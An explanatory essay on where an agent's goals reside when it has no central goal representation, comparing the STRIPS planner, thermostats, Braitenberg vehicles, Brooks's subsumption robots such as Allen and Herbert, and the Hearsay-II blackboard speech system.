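# Where goals are in agents built without a central goal representation

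## What does it mean for an agent to have no central goal representation?

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. People usually describe agents by their goals, such as winning a chess game or reaching a delivery address. In some agents, a programmer can find the piece of memory that holds the goal and replace it with another. Other agents repeatedly bring about the same outcome although no part of them stores that outcome. Examples include robots made of layered reflexes, such as the ones Rodney Brooks built at MIT in the 1980s, blackboard systems, in which independent specialist programs read and post results in a shared workspace, and programs run by many small processes that compete to run. It is hard to say where the goal of such an agent is, or whether it has one, and it is not obvious what to change when the agent does the wrong thing.

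### A planner with a goal formula

By contrast, an agent with a central goal representation has a single internal statement of its goal, which the whole agent uses. One example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, worked on from 1966 through 1972. Shakey had a television camera and could find its way between rooms and push boxes around.

Shakey's planning program was STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). It takes three inputs: a state, which lists what is true now as statements in logic; a set of operators, which describe what the robot can do; and a goal formula. In one example, the robot has to gather three boxes in one place.

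```
State:     ATR(a), AT(BOX1, b), AT(BOX2, c), AT(BOX3, d)

Goal:      for some place x,
           AT(BOX1, x) and AT(BOX2, x) and AT(BOX3, x)

Operator:  push(k, m, n)    push object k from place m to place n
           precondition:    ATR(m) and AT(k, m)
           delete list:     ATR(m), AT(k, m)
           add list:        ATR(n), AT(k, n)
```

ATR gives the robot's position, and AT gives the position of a box. The precondition must hold before the robot can push. The delete list contains what stops being true after the push, and the add list contains what becomes true.

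STRIPS first tries to prove the goal formula from the current state. If the proof succeeds, no action is needed. If it fails, the program treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the current state and the goal, and searches for an operator whose add list would let the proof go further, such as pushing BOX2 to place b. That operator's precondition (the robot has to be where BOX2 is) becomes a subgoal, and the program repeats the procedure on it. The finished plan has four steps: go from a to c, push BOX2 to b, go from b to d, and push BOX3 to b.

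In this example, the formula, rather than the pushing and going operators, specifies that the boxes should be gathered, and replacing the formula redirects the machine. Fikes and Nilsson showed this in a larger world that had four rooms off a corridor, with three boxes and a light switch in the robot's room. They ran three goal formulas with the same starting state and operators.

| Goal formula | Plan that STRIPS found |
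|---|---|
| STATUS(LIGHTSWITCH1, ON) | Go to box 1, climb on it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb on it, turn on the light |
| NEXTTO(BOX1, BOX2) and NEXTTO(BOX2, BOX3) | Go to box 2, push it to box 1, go to box 3, push it to box 2 |
| ATROBOT(f), where f is in another room | Go to door 1, go through it to the corridor, go to door 4, go through it, go to f |

The first plan includes a useless climb, which Fikes and Nilsson attribute to the program's search method. They also mention in a footnote that the real robot could not climb boxes or turn on light switches. Goals and skills are therefore separate in two ways. One set of skills can serve many goals, and a goal formula can specify an outcome that the robot's skills cannot achieve.

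Even Shakey did not rely on its planner for everything. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, divides the system into five levels, with the planner, STRIPS, near the top. A lower level held a library of ready-made routines such as "PUSH" and "GO TO," each with its own perception, control and error correction. Nilsson compares them to an animal's instincts. A "GO TO" routine works toward reaching its destination whatever goal formula STRIPS holds. Calling Shakey's goal central therefore describes what directs the robot as a whole, and leaves open what each routine is doing on its own.

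### A thermostat and a vehicle with two wires

A thermostat has something like a goal formula, though a very small one. In the version that McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, discusses, the device compares the room temperature T with a set temperature T* and follows this rule:

- If T is more than a degree below T*, turn the heat on.
- If T is more than a degree above T*, turn the heat off.
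- Otherwise, leave the heat as it is.

If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 68 to 72, the same switch, sensor and furnace will hold the room at 72. The set temperature is a stored value, and changing it changes the system's goal.

The light-seeking vehicle comes from a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who published it in 1984 in his book *Vehicles*. It has two light sensors in front, two motors behind, and two wires. Each wire runs from a sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor turns. Suppose there is a lamp ahead and to the left. As the University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains, the left sensor then sends the larger signal, the right motor turns faster than the left, and the vehicle veers toward the lamp. In symbols, with s for the signal from each sensor, k for the motor speed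 per unit of signal and w for the distance between the wheels:

rate of turning left = (k / w) × (s_left − s_right)

When the lamp is straight ahead, the two signals are equal, so the vehicle drives straight, speeding up as the light gets brighter. It can approach the lamp from the left or the right, and it turns again if someone moves the lamp while it is on the way.

The thermostat's rule contains T*, the temperature the room should have, while the vehicle's rule contains only the current brightness on each side and has no term for how bright it should be or where the vehicle should end up. No part of the vehicle holds a set value, although one could call a brightness difference of zero its set value because that is where it stops turning. Zero is just the point at which the two signals cancel, and the vehicle has no dial for changing it.

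### Central, stored in several places, or implicit

A single thermostat in a single room has a central goal representation in a minimal sense. McCarthy's house had three thermostats. One upstairs and another downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to their floors, and a third switched the furnace on and off to keep the central hot water at the right temperature. The goal was stored in several places, since each thermostat held a value that affected how warm the house was, but none represented "a comfortable house." Anyone who wanted the whole house cooler had to adjust at least two thermostats, because adjusting only one would leave one floor cold and the other warm.

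The vehicle's goal is implicit, meaning that its behavior serves an end that no component represents. Its only components are two sensors, two wires and two motors. The house also has no single place where its goals are stored, but they are represented in its set values, and someone could find and list every one.

So far, "goal" has been used broadly enough to cover the three machines, to mean an end state or pattern that an agent's behavior tends to bring about or maintain from varied starting points and despite disturbances. A goal representation is, more narrowly, an internal state that stands for an end and that other processes use to choose actions.

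*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats goals as representations from the outset and identifies two properties of them. Goals control behavior rationally, and they combine with other goals and with knowledge about the world. Psychologists use the second property as a test. They train a rat to run to water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops running to the old spot after only a little training, they take this as evidence that a goal was guiding it. If it keeps going there, they attribute this to habit. A planner can easily combine goals written as formulas, since "and" joins any two formulas.

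Behaviors do not combine as well as goals do, as Abel and Ho show with the example of a rat collecting cheese. One route leads to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another leads to the same big cheese and a small pink one. A rat that averages the two routes may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas a planner with the combined goal would collect all three. The vehicle has only its behavior to combine, so it has no goal in Abel and Ho's sense. The thermostat is a doubtful case because its set temperature doesn't combine with anything.

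Other writers, such as Rosenbloom (2023) in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, hold that an agent's goals may be explicit or implicit. Rosenbloom assumes that many living things have only implicit ones. A page on the forum LessWrong describes implicit goal-directedness in agents that learn a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. Such a policy can make the agent's surroundings settle into a certain state even though the agent does not explicitly represent that state internally. The wider usage, which includes implicit goals, seems better here. Under the narrower one, the vehicle and Brooks's robots would have no goals by definition, yet they are interesting because they act so much as if they did.

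Goal-directedness, finally, is the degree to which behavior is organized around an end, however the agent produces that behavior. Braitenberg's simplest vehicles easily get stuck in corners, according to course notes from the University of Sussex. The planner STRIPS found a route through two doors to get its robot to a spot in another room. Both behaviors are organized around reaching a place, but the planner's is much more so.

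### Locating, attributing and correcting

People who ask about a machine's goal may be asking any of three questions, and answering one often does not help answer the others.

Locating a goal means finding a component, or a set of components, that can be changed to redirect the agent to a different end while leaving its skills intact. Shakey's goal formula and the thermostat's dial each meet this test. In McCarthy's house, the three set values meet it together.

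The test is harder to apply to the vehicle. Uncrossing its wires makes it turn away from lamps instead of toward them, which changes its goal. But the wiring was also the vehicle's whole skill at steering, so the skill did not stay intact while the goal changed. If we instead replace the light sensors with heat sensors and leave the wires alone, the vehicle would presumably drive at radiators, steering exactly as before. By the test, the sensors then have some claim to be where the goal is, even though a sensor's signal indicates only how bright things are, not how bright they should be. A part can therefore pass the test for locating a goal without being a goal representation, and the two are easy to confuse in bigger systems.

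Attributing a goal to an agent means explaining or predicting its behavior by saying that it pursues a certain end. The attribution is justified if it is useful, and making it doesn't require looking inside the agent. McCarthy calls it useful to ascribe mental qualities to a machine when this helps someone understand its structure, predict what it will do, or repair it. He ascribes three beliefs to his thermostat (too cold, too hot, OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but concedes that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat. He thinks they are useful for systems whose structure people understand poorly, or that would take far too long to simulate fully.

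Attributing a goal to an agent from its behavior is difficult because several attributions can fit the same behavior. Braitenberg wrote, half in jest, that the vehicle with crossed wires "dislikes" light sources and is "aggressive," because it rushes at them as if to destroy them. "It seeks light" and "it attacks lamps" predict the same run until the collision. Braitenberg also described a vehicle in which light slows the motors and each wire connects a sensor to the motor on the same side. This vehicle also turns toward the lamp but comes to rest facing it, and he wrote that it "loves" the source. An observer who saw only the first half of each run would have a hard time telling which vehicle was "aggressive" and which "loves" the light.

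*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes behavioral approaches, which estimate goals from what an agent does, from mechanistic approaches, which look for goals in its internal states. Attributing goals corresponds to the first and locating them to the second. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach measures anything objective.

Correcting a goal means changing an agent that serves the wrong end so that it serves the right one, without wrecking its skills. The test is to run the agent again in conditions that differ from those in which the fault appeared. This doesn't require locating the goal. Someone who wants the vehicle to avoid lamps can uncross the wires and watch what it does, without ever forming a view about where the goal was. Knowing where the goals are may also be no use if the fault lies elsewhere. When the upstairs of McCarthy's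 house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat was wrongly registering cold or the furnace thermostat was misreading the water temperature. Neither was. The problem was not a stored goal but a valve that had stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its makers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin but went to the coin's old location after researchers moved it. This kind of failure is harder to describe when nothing in the agent encodes a goal, because nobody can look up which goal the agent acquired, and its behavior in training may fit several.

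### Five places where the goal might be

It is easy to say where the planner's goal is, but for the vehicle and more capable agents like it, philosophers and engineers can choose from five kinds of answer.

- The goal is in a component after all, and people have not looked hard enough or have looked for the wrong sort of thing.
- It is in the interaction of components, since one wire alone would only drive the vehicle in circles and two crossed ones take it to the lamp.
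- It is partly in the surroundings, because the steering rule leads to a lamp only in a world where light gets brighter as one gets closer.
- It is in the history of the agent, in what a designer built it to do or in what natural selection or training favored.
- It is in the observer's description, and "the vehicle is after the light" is a convenient way for a person to summarize what two wires do.

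## How does a robot built from layered reflexes come to collect soda cans?

Herbert was a mobile robot that roamed offices at MIT in the late 1980s, took empty soda cans from people's desks and carried them home. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, wrote in his 1989 thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, that its only goal was to collect and return such cans. Yet Herbert had no goal formula like Shakey's, and no planner. Its program consisted of more than 40 small processes spread over 24 processors, and each process had a much simpler job than collecting cans, such as closing the hand when an object came between the fingers.

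Herbert's program used the subsumption architecture, a design that Rodney Brooks had introduced a few years earlier with a robot called Allen. The design is easier to understand in Allen, which had no arm and only moved around.

### Layers that each work alone

Most robot builders of the early 1980s divided a control program into three stages. The first turned sensor readings into a model of the world, the second used the model and a goal to make a plan, and the third carried out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls this approach sense-plan-act and points out that information moves through it in only one direction. The robot can do nothing until its builders have finished all three stages.

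Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the control program by what the robot should be able to do, and listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders around, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Level 3 adds maps and routes, and the highest levels involve reasoning about objects and planning changes to the world. The engineer first builds a complete robot that can do level 0, debugs it and never alters it again, then adds each further layer on top in the same way. Each layer connects sensors to motors, so the robot works as soon as the first layer is finished.

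A layer consists of behavior modules, self-contained processes that connect particular sensor readings to particular actions. Each module is a finite state machine, a device that is in one of a few named states and changes state when a specified event occurs. Brooks needed no more than sixteen states for any module. One module, called Avoid, waits until it has received both a reading of nearby obstacles and a desired heading. It then combines the two into a direction of travel, sends a motor command if the resulting motion is large enough to matter, and goes back to waiting.

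Modules can store a few values, but they share no memory and cannot read each other's values. They communicate only by sending short messages along fixed wires. Each input holds only the latest message, which the next one overwrites whether or not the module has used it. The sender gets no acknowledgment. Messages are often lost, but the design tolerates this because a new reading soon follows.

Higher layers take control through two kinds of extra wire. In inhibition, a message on the extra wire blocks another module's output for a short time. In suppression, the message replaces the usual input to a module, which responds to it as it would to the original. The lower layer keeps running and sending commands, but they don't get through.

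*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which each blocking message lasts for only two clock ticks, each 0.04 seconds long on most of the robots. A higher layer therefore has to send messages continuously to keep control. If it stops, the layer below regains control of the motors in less than a tenth of a second.

These wires are the robot's arbitration, the mechanism that determines which module's command reaches the motors when several conflict. The designer settles in advance which command wins by choosing where each wire ends. A planner in the sense-plan-act design could compare two courses of action against the goal and choose the better one, but nothing in a subsumption robot makes that comparison while it runs.

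### Allen avoids, wanders and explores

Allen had a ring of twelve sonars. Its lowest layer treated every echo as an obstacle that pushes the robot away, with a force that falls off with the square of the distance. If obstacle i is at distance d_i, and u_i is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the robot toward it, the total push is:

F = −(u_1 / d_1² + u_2 / d_2² + u_3 / d_3² + …)

Suppose a desk is 1 meter straight ahead and a wall is 2 meters to the left. In arbitrary units, the desk pushes the robot backward with a strength of 1, and the wall pushes it to the right with a strength of 1/4. The two pushes add up to one of about 1.03, pointing backward and about 14 degrees toward the right. When the sum is above a threshold, a module called Runaway commands a turn and a short drive in that direction. Another module, Collide, sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead, even if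 the robot is standing still and the signal has no effect.

With only this layer running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives. It ran for some hours without a collision, although Brooks's 1986 paper notes that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. An observer could reasonably say that Allen wanted to be left alone in the open, but the program contains no description of an open space. It only computes a sum of pushes, which is small when the robot is in an open space. Similarly, Braitenberg's vehicle stops turning when its two light signals cancel.

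The second layer adds a module that produces a new random heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module treats this heading as a pull and adds it to the push from the obstacles. If the pull in the example is straight ahead with a strength of 1.5, subtracting the desk's push leaves a forward force of 0.5, and the wall's push adds 0.25 to the right. The robot sets off about 27 degrees to the right of straight ahead and misses the desk. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's because it already includes the push from the obstacles. The halt reflex works as before.

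The third layer, unlike the first two, gives the robot a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook inhibits wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. (Brooks intended to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but that module was unfinished, so the robot used its sonars.) The search yields an angle to turn and a distance to travel, which Brooks calls a goal specification. A module called Pathplan receives these two numbers and sends headings to Avoid, which suppress the random headings.

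The lower layers may push the robot off course at any time without signaling that they have done so. A module called Integrate therefore adds up the wheels' movements. The Pathplan module compares the total with the angle and distance it was given, and sends a corrected heading if the robot has drifted. Pathplan stops when the total is close enough. This method cannot detect wheel slip. In a simulation with random errors of up to 5 percent in each turn and each forward movement, the robot reached its destinations only approximately. The physical robot detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached the place it had picked, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

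Allen's third layer contains a goal representation. The two numbers stand for a place, and Pathplan uses them to choose headings. Different numbers would send the robot somewhere else without impairing its ability to dodge people, so they also pass the test for locating a goal. But they are not a central goal representation, because Runaway and Collide don't receive them. They also specify only the current destination. The robot visits one distant spot after another because Whenlook starts a new search each time the robot has been idle for a while, and this larger pattern is not stored anywhere.

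Sometimes the sonars gave a false reading and the third layer picked a destination on the far side of a wall. Allen then drove toward the wall until the push from the wall balanced the pull of the destination. With a pull of 1.5, the two would balance where 1 / d² = 1.5, or about 0.82 meters from the wall, a figure that appears nowhere in the program. Allen stood there until Whenlook detected that it was idle and started a search for another corridor. Two canceling forces and a timer thus produced what looks to an observer like trying to get past an obstacle, giving up and thinking of somewhere else to go.

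### A snail that reaches its food without looking for it

Connell's thesis uses a coastal snail to show how much a few reflexes can do without even a stored destination. The snail feeds on algae in cracks in the rocks just above the waterline. Connell describes its control system as a stack of reflexes, in which the later ones override the earlier ones:

- Crawl upward, against gravity.
- Crawl away from light.
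- When upside down, crawl toward light instead.
- When out of the water, crawl away from light again, even upside down.

Suppose the snail starts on the seabed, some way from the shore. The rocks look darker than the sand, so it crawls toward them and climbs them. On the way up it comes to a notch in the rock and goes in because the notch is dark. It climbs the back wall and ends up on the ceiling. Being upside down underwater makes it crawl toward the light, so it leaves the notch and resumes its climb. Above the waterline it comes to another dark crack and goes in. The third reflex no longer applies out of the water, so the snail stays in the crack, where the algae are.

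Without the reversal, the snail would stay in the first underwater notch. If the reversal also worked in air, the snail would crawl straight out of the crack that contains its food. The reflexes lead the snail to food only in combination, and only on a shoreline where the rocks are darker than the sand and algae grow in damp cracks. None of the reflexes responds to algae, so if somebody moved the algae to the seabed, the snail would presumably climb past them and settle in the same crack as before.

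This makes it unclear what the snail's goal is, even on a broad definition of "goal." Its behavior tends to bring it to a dark crack above the waterline, from many starting points and despite obstacles. It leads the snail to food only where cracks and food occur together. An observer who had only seen them together could treat either one as the snail's goal and predict its movements equally well.

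Brooks's group built a robot called Squirt that works in much the same way. It weighed about 50 grams, and its program took up 1,300 bytes. According to Brooks, its lowest layer moved it in a spiral whenever its sensor registered light, and stopped it when it reached a dark spot. Once it was in the dark, a second layer used two microphones to locate sounds. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, this layer suppressed the first one and sent Squirt straight toward the source of the noise. The first layer then took over again and resumed the spiral if the new spot was bright. Over time Squirt drifted toward wherever people were busiest and hid nearby, although neither layer measured how busy a place was.

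### Herbert and one soda can

Connell went further than Brooks had with Allen by removing messages between modules. In Herbert, as Brooks describes it, each module that produced behavior took input from sensors and sent output to an arbitration network, which drove the motors. The modules had no other internal links. The arm still had to reach out at the right moment and not in the middle of a corridor. In practice, this timing came from each module reacting to changes in the world that other modules had caused.

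When Herbert began searching for a can, some of its modules used 30 infrared sensors to avoid obstacles, and others followed walls. Together they took the robot around the office area and into people's rooms. Meanwhile, a laser scanner measured depth out to about 12 feet in front of the robot and produced one coarse image per second. A group of processors examined the images for shapes like a soda can.

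When the scanner picked out such a shape, the can finder drove the base until the arm was lined up in front of it, and the base then stopped. The fifteen modules that controlled the arm read sensors on the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels were still, without any signal from the can finder that a can was ready. They used simple sensors on the hand to search the space in front of the robot, which let them cope with many different cluttered desktops. When these sensors found the can, the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on each side.

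The can now interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, which set off a grasp reflex that closed the hand. The closed hand triggered the modules that pulled the arm back. Herbert then took the can home, navigating with a compass and its proximity sensors.

No part of Herbert stored this sequence, although it looks like a plan with steps. Each step left the world, or the robot's own body, in a condition that triggered the next. Brooks saw two advantages in this. If something came toward Herbert in the middle of the job, it could respond at once, since it had no expectations to revise. It could also benefit from luck. If a person put a soda can in its hand, the hand would close and the arm would retract, just as if Herbert had found the can itself.

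The handover also shows the limits of describing Herbert as a robot that "collects soda cans." That description predicts that Herbert will approach a can on a desk, and it explains why the arm extends there. When somebody places an object between the fingers, the grasp reflex is the better predictor, because it responds to anything that interrupts the beam. Whether the object is a soda can affects the can finder and, to a lesser extent, the arm's search, but the hand doesn't test for it.

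### How well it worked

Brooks focuses on what Herbert could do. Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is less flattering. He considers Herbert's abilities impressive even by the standards of 1998, but calls the robot very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever having retrieved a can from start to finish without a flaw. No subsumption robot matched its abilities in the years that followed, and Gat suspects the architecture had reached its limit.

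If he is right, Herbert is weaker evidence than it first appears. Connell did demonstrate working obstacle avoidance, wall following, recognition of can-like objects and arm search. But while a robot that reliably brings about an end without representing it would be an excellent example of an implicit goal, one that sometimes completes the task, with mistakes, is a less clear example. Herbert does tend toward its end from many starting points, but its behavior is organized around that end less tightly than its designers hoped.

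Gat compares Herbert with Tooth, a robot completed in the summer of 1989. Tooth was 30 centimeters long and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for Styrofoam cups, picked them up and brought them back to a light bulb. Tooth and an outdoor successor, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. Like Herbert, both had layers, but a higher layer gave input or advice to the layer below instead of overriding its results.

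Like Herbert, Tooth and Rocky III had no replaceable goal, and giving them a different task meant rewriting the control program, so the lack of a stored goal does not explain why Herbert failed. Gat also concedes that Herbert's task was much harder, since it had to find its cans with a laser vision system. The comparison is still evidence against using overriding as the only way to join layers, and it suggests that a robot needs an orderly way of combining its parts more than it needs a central goal.

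Two other weaknesses are more closely related to how Herbert worked. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who tried the subsumption architecture and found that very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. This is a problem when layers communicate through the world. Herbert's wheels, for example, stand still when the can finder has lined up the arm, but also whenever the base stops for another reason, and the wheel sensors give the same reading each time. Hartley also found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behavior could mean redesigning the whole controller, which is the opposite of what Brooks had promised.

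The other weakness is a lack of memory. Sonar can miss a wall when the sound bounces off it at an angle, as light does from a mirror. A robot that acts only on its current readings may drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier. Gat's remedy is to give the robot a limited memory. In the architectures he prefers, the fastest component stores as little as possible, a second keeps a record of the past, and a third makes predictions and plans.

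### What Brooks said about goals

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks wrote that "seemingly goal-directed behavior" in these robots emerges from simpler behaviors that are not directed at goals. He added in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that each layer can be thought of as having an "implicit purpose," and that the robot needs no explicit representation of goals from which some process selects what to do next. The robot is a collection of competing behaviors with "no central purposeful locus of control," but an observer sees a coherent pattern and attributes central control to it.

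Readers often took Brooks to be rejecting every kind of internal representation. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his later reply that this criticism was invalid. He rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals within the machine, but he allowed representations that are partial models of the world. Allen already had one, a rough map of the obstacles around it that its sonar module produced. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Allen in a clear sense does not represent its environment, because it has no model it could use for planning or reasoning. He adds that some of its internal states could still be said to represent states of the world, because they depend on those states of the world.

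The claim about central control is the best supported of the three. Anyone can check it against the wiring, and neither Allen nor Herbert has a module that directs all the others. But the lack of a central controller doesn't imply that observers are wrong to attribute a goal. Someone who expects Herbert to take the can from a desk and leave the stapler has made a good prediction, whatever they imagine is going on inside.

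The claim that explicit goals are unnecessary holds for only some of Brooks's robots. It holds for Squirt and for the first two layers of Allen, but Allen's third layer steers by an angle and a distance that Brooks had called a goal specification five years earlier. Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, is a more striking exception. It built a map out of modules, one for each landmark it encountered, with links between neighboring landmarks. A person could send it to a place by pressing a button on the robot. Activation then spread from the module for that place through its neighbors, and the robot followed the activation from landmark to landmark without computing a complete route.

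Brooks stressed that Toto's map was entirely distributed, but the robot's destination was still identifiable. It was the place from which activation spread, and pressing another button changed it. This work from Brooks's own laboratory shows that a robot with no central controller can still have a goal that a person can point to and replace, although Brooks tended to reject central controllers and such goals together.

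Researchers disagreed at the time about how far the approach could extend beyond such robots. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature without concepts can do.

### Trigger conditions as small goal statements

Each module in Herbert has a rule that computes a command from sensor readings and a condition that determines when the module is active. Connell observed in his thesis that the condition can serve as a statement of the module's goal, which complicates Brooks's position. If a module is active only while some state of affairs holds, and its action ends that state, then the opposite of the condition describes what the module is for. McCarthy's thermostat, for example, heats when the room is too cold, and its goal is a room that is not too cold.

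If the remark were true of every module, Herbert would have many explicit goals, though small ones. We can test the remark on the modules described above.

| Module | Active when | Opposite of the condition | Is that the module's end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway (Allen) | The push from obstacles is above a threshold | The push is small | Yes, the robot is clear of obstacles |
| Spiral search (Squirt) | The sensor registers light | The sensor registers darkness | Yes, the robot is hidden |
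| Whenlook (Allen) | The robot has been idle for a few seconds | The robot is busy | More or less, since a new search gets it moving |
| Start of arm movement (Herbert) | The wheels are still | The wheels are turning | No |
| Grasp reflex (Herbert) | Something interrupts the beam between the fingers | Nothing is between the fingers | No, this is the reverse of a successful grasp |

The remark holds only for modules that work by removing their own trigger. Runaway's threshold is a stored number that an engineer could adjust, much like a thermostat's setting, and lowering it would presumably make the robot keep a greater distance from things. For other modules, the trigger is only a cue to begin. The arm reaches when the wheels are still because that is a good moment to reach, and it has no tendency to set them turning again. The method gives a plainly wrong answer for the grasp reflex, because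 the beam is still interrupted after the hand has closed around a can.

Herbert's ability to collect cans depends heavily on cues of the second sort, because they trigger each module to take over from the last. So a reader cannot work out the whole robot's goal by listing its trigger conditions and taking their opposites. Someone with a complete list of the thermostat settings in McCarthy's house could at least tell roughly how warm the house would be. A complete list of Herbert's triggers would contain still wheels, an interrupted beam and many distances to walls. To discover that the robot collects cans, the reader would have to work out what each action does to the world and which trigger it sets off next, or run the robot and watch.

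The can finder comes closer than any other module to holding the goal. It responds to a certain shape, and if an engineer made it respond to paper cups instead, the robot would probably drive up to cups, provided the hand could grip them. By the test for locating a goal, then, part of Herbert's goal is in the can finder, much as part of the vehicle's goal was in its light sensors. The can finder determines what kind of thing Herbert approaches, but it doesn't affect whether Herbert picks the thing up or where it takes it afterward.

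## Where is the goal in a blackboard system?

Herbert's modules passed work along by changing the world. When the base stopped, the still wheels triggered the arm. The specialist programs in a blackboard system, known as knowledge sources, do much the same, but they change a shared data structure called the blackboard. They don't call one another. Each starts when something it can use appears on the blackboard, then adds a partial result, which may be what another knowledge source needs to start.

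The classic example is Hearsay-II, a program that a group at Carnegie-Mellon University developed from 1973 to 1976 to understand spoken questions. Because its partial results are all entries on the blackboard, one can follow a run step by step and examine what each part contributed to the final result.

### Knowledge sources, levels and a scheduler

Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) gives examples such as "List those articles." The program had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a grammar that determined which sentences were legal. The main difficulty was ambiguity. If one stretch of sound fits "till" about as well as "tell," and a later stretch fits both "rings" and "brings," there are already four possible phrases.

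The blackboard's levels run from measurements of the sound through segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases to a query for the database. Each entry is a hypothesis about part of the recording. One might be that the word "by" occurs between 0.52 and 0.72 seconds, with a credibility rating of 80 out of 100. Hypotheses that contradict each other can stay on the board together.

The September 1976 version had 13 knowledge sources. Each has a condition, which describes what must appear on the blackboard, and an action, which adds or changes hypotheses. One proposes words whenever new syllables appear. PREDICT takes a phrase and lists every word the grammar allows just before or after it, and VERIFY checks those words against the sound. RPOL rates each new or changed hypothesis.

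A single new entry can trigger far more knowledge sources than the computer can practically run. A scheduler therefore keeps a queue of pending actions, calculates a priority for each, and runs the one with the highest. That action changes the board, which triggers more knowledge sources, and the cycle repeats. To set a priority, the scheduler uses the hypotheses that triggered the action, a short description of what the action is likely to add, and the best hypotheses so far for each stretch of the recording. It has no built-in information about particular knowledge sources and no preset sequence of steps to follow.

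### One question in 39 steps

Erman and colleagues trace how the program processed a 2.25-second question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" These are the main steps, with ratings in parentheses.

| Step | What the program did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proposed words from syllables | 90 words, of which 4 were correct |
| 6 | Looked for promising starting points | "are" (97), "and Feldman" (90), "eight" (85), "Shaw and Marvin" (75) |
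| 11–13 | Extended "are" to the right | "are Reddy" (91), "are any" (86) |
| 14–16 | Extended "and Feldman" to the left | "Feigenbaum and Feldman" (85) |
| 17–18 | Extended it again | "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (84) |
| 23–25 | Extended it again and merged two phrases | "are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (85) |
| 26 | Compared rivals with the complete sentence | Several dozen rivals dropped |
| 27–37 | Extended the remaining rivals | "are Reddy cited by" (80) and others |
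| 38 | Stopped | The complete sentence accepted |
| 39 | Translated the sentence | A database query |

At step 11, the grammar allowed 292 words after "are," and VERIFY rejected 277 of them because they did not fit the sound. The highest-rated of the remaining 15, "Reddy," was wrong. A program that always extended its highest-rated phrase would have continued with "are Reddy." The scheduler also considers phrases rated almost as high, so it moved to the other end of the recording and found "Feigenbaum." That word had a lower rating than "Reddy" but covered much more of the sound, and length raises a phrase's priority.

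From then on the program mostly worked backward through the question. When it put "any" in front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman," the board already held the phrase "are any," which ended with the same word. The knowledge source that joins phrases detected this and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence.

The correct sentence was now on the blackboard, but the program could evaluate it only by its rating of 85, and some unfinished phrase might still have grown into a sentence with a higher rating. A knowledge source called STOP removed the phrases that were unlikely to do so, and the program worked on the others for eleven more steps. STOP accepted the sentence only when the search had stalled.

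### Accuracy and a simpler rival

At the end of 1976, the group tested Hearsay-II on 23 new sentences from one speaker. It produced the wrong database query for 9 percent of them and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. DARPA, the US defense research agency that sponsored the work, had asked for wrong queries on less than 10 percent of sentences, but with many speakers.

HARPY, a second program from the same university, did better. Its builders combined the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation rules into one network of 15,000 nodes that represented every legal sentence, and a simple search found the path that best matched the sound. HARPY got 5 percent of the queries wrong and needed about a third as much computing. Erman and colleagues think it did better because it searched more broadly, had better rules for how words run together, and had been tuned more. They expected Hearsay-II's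 design to work better in tasks that need more varied knowledge, because programmers can add or remove a knowledge source without rewriting the rest.

### Which part holds "understand the sentence"?

Erman and colleagues describe Hearsay-II's goal as finding the complete interpretation of the recording that scores highest on an evaluation function. No entry on the blackboard states this goal. We can apply the test for locating a goal to see whether some other part of the program serves the same role as such an entry.

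Most of the knowledge sources supply skills. The one that turns segments into syllables would do the same job in a program that counted syllables or taught pronunciation. PREDICT has the whole grammar but uses it only to list a phrase's possible neighbors.

One experiment suggests that the goal isn't in the scheduler, though the scheduler looks like a better candidate because its priorities are meant to estimate how useful an action is for recognizing the sentence. The group compared the normal scheduler with a version that ran every triggered action without ranking them. The share of test sentences with word-for-word errors rose from 29 percent to 48 percent, and processing took more than twice as long. (These figures aren't comparable with the 19 percent above because the program was in a different state of development.) But the version without priorities still searched for the best complete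 sentence and found the right one about half the time, so the priorities help the program reach its goal efficiently without determining what the goal is.

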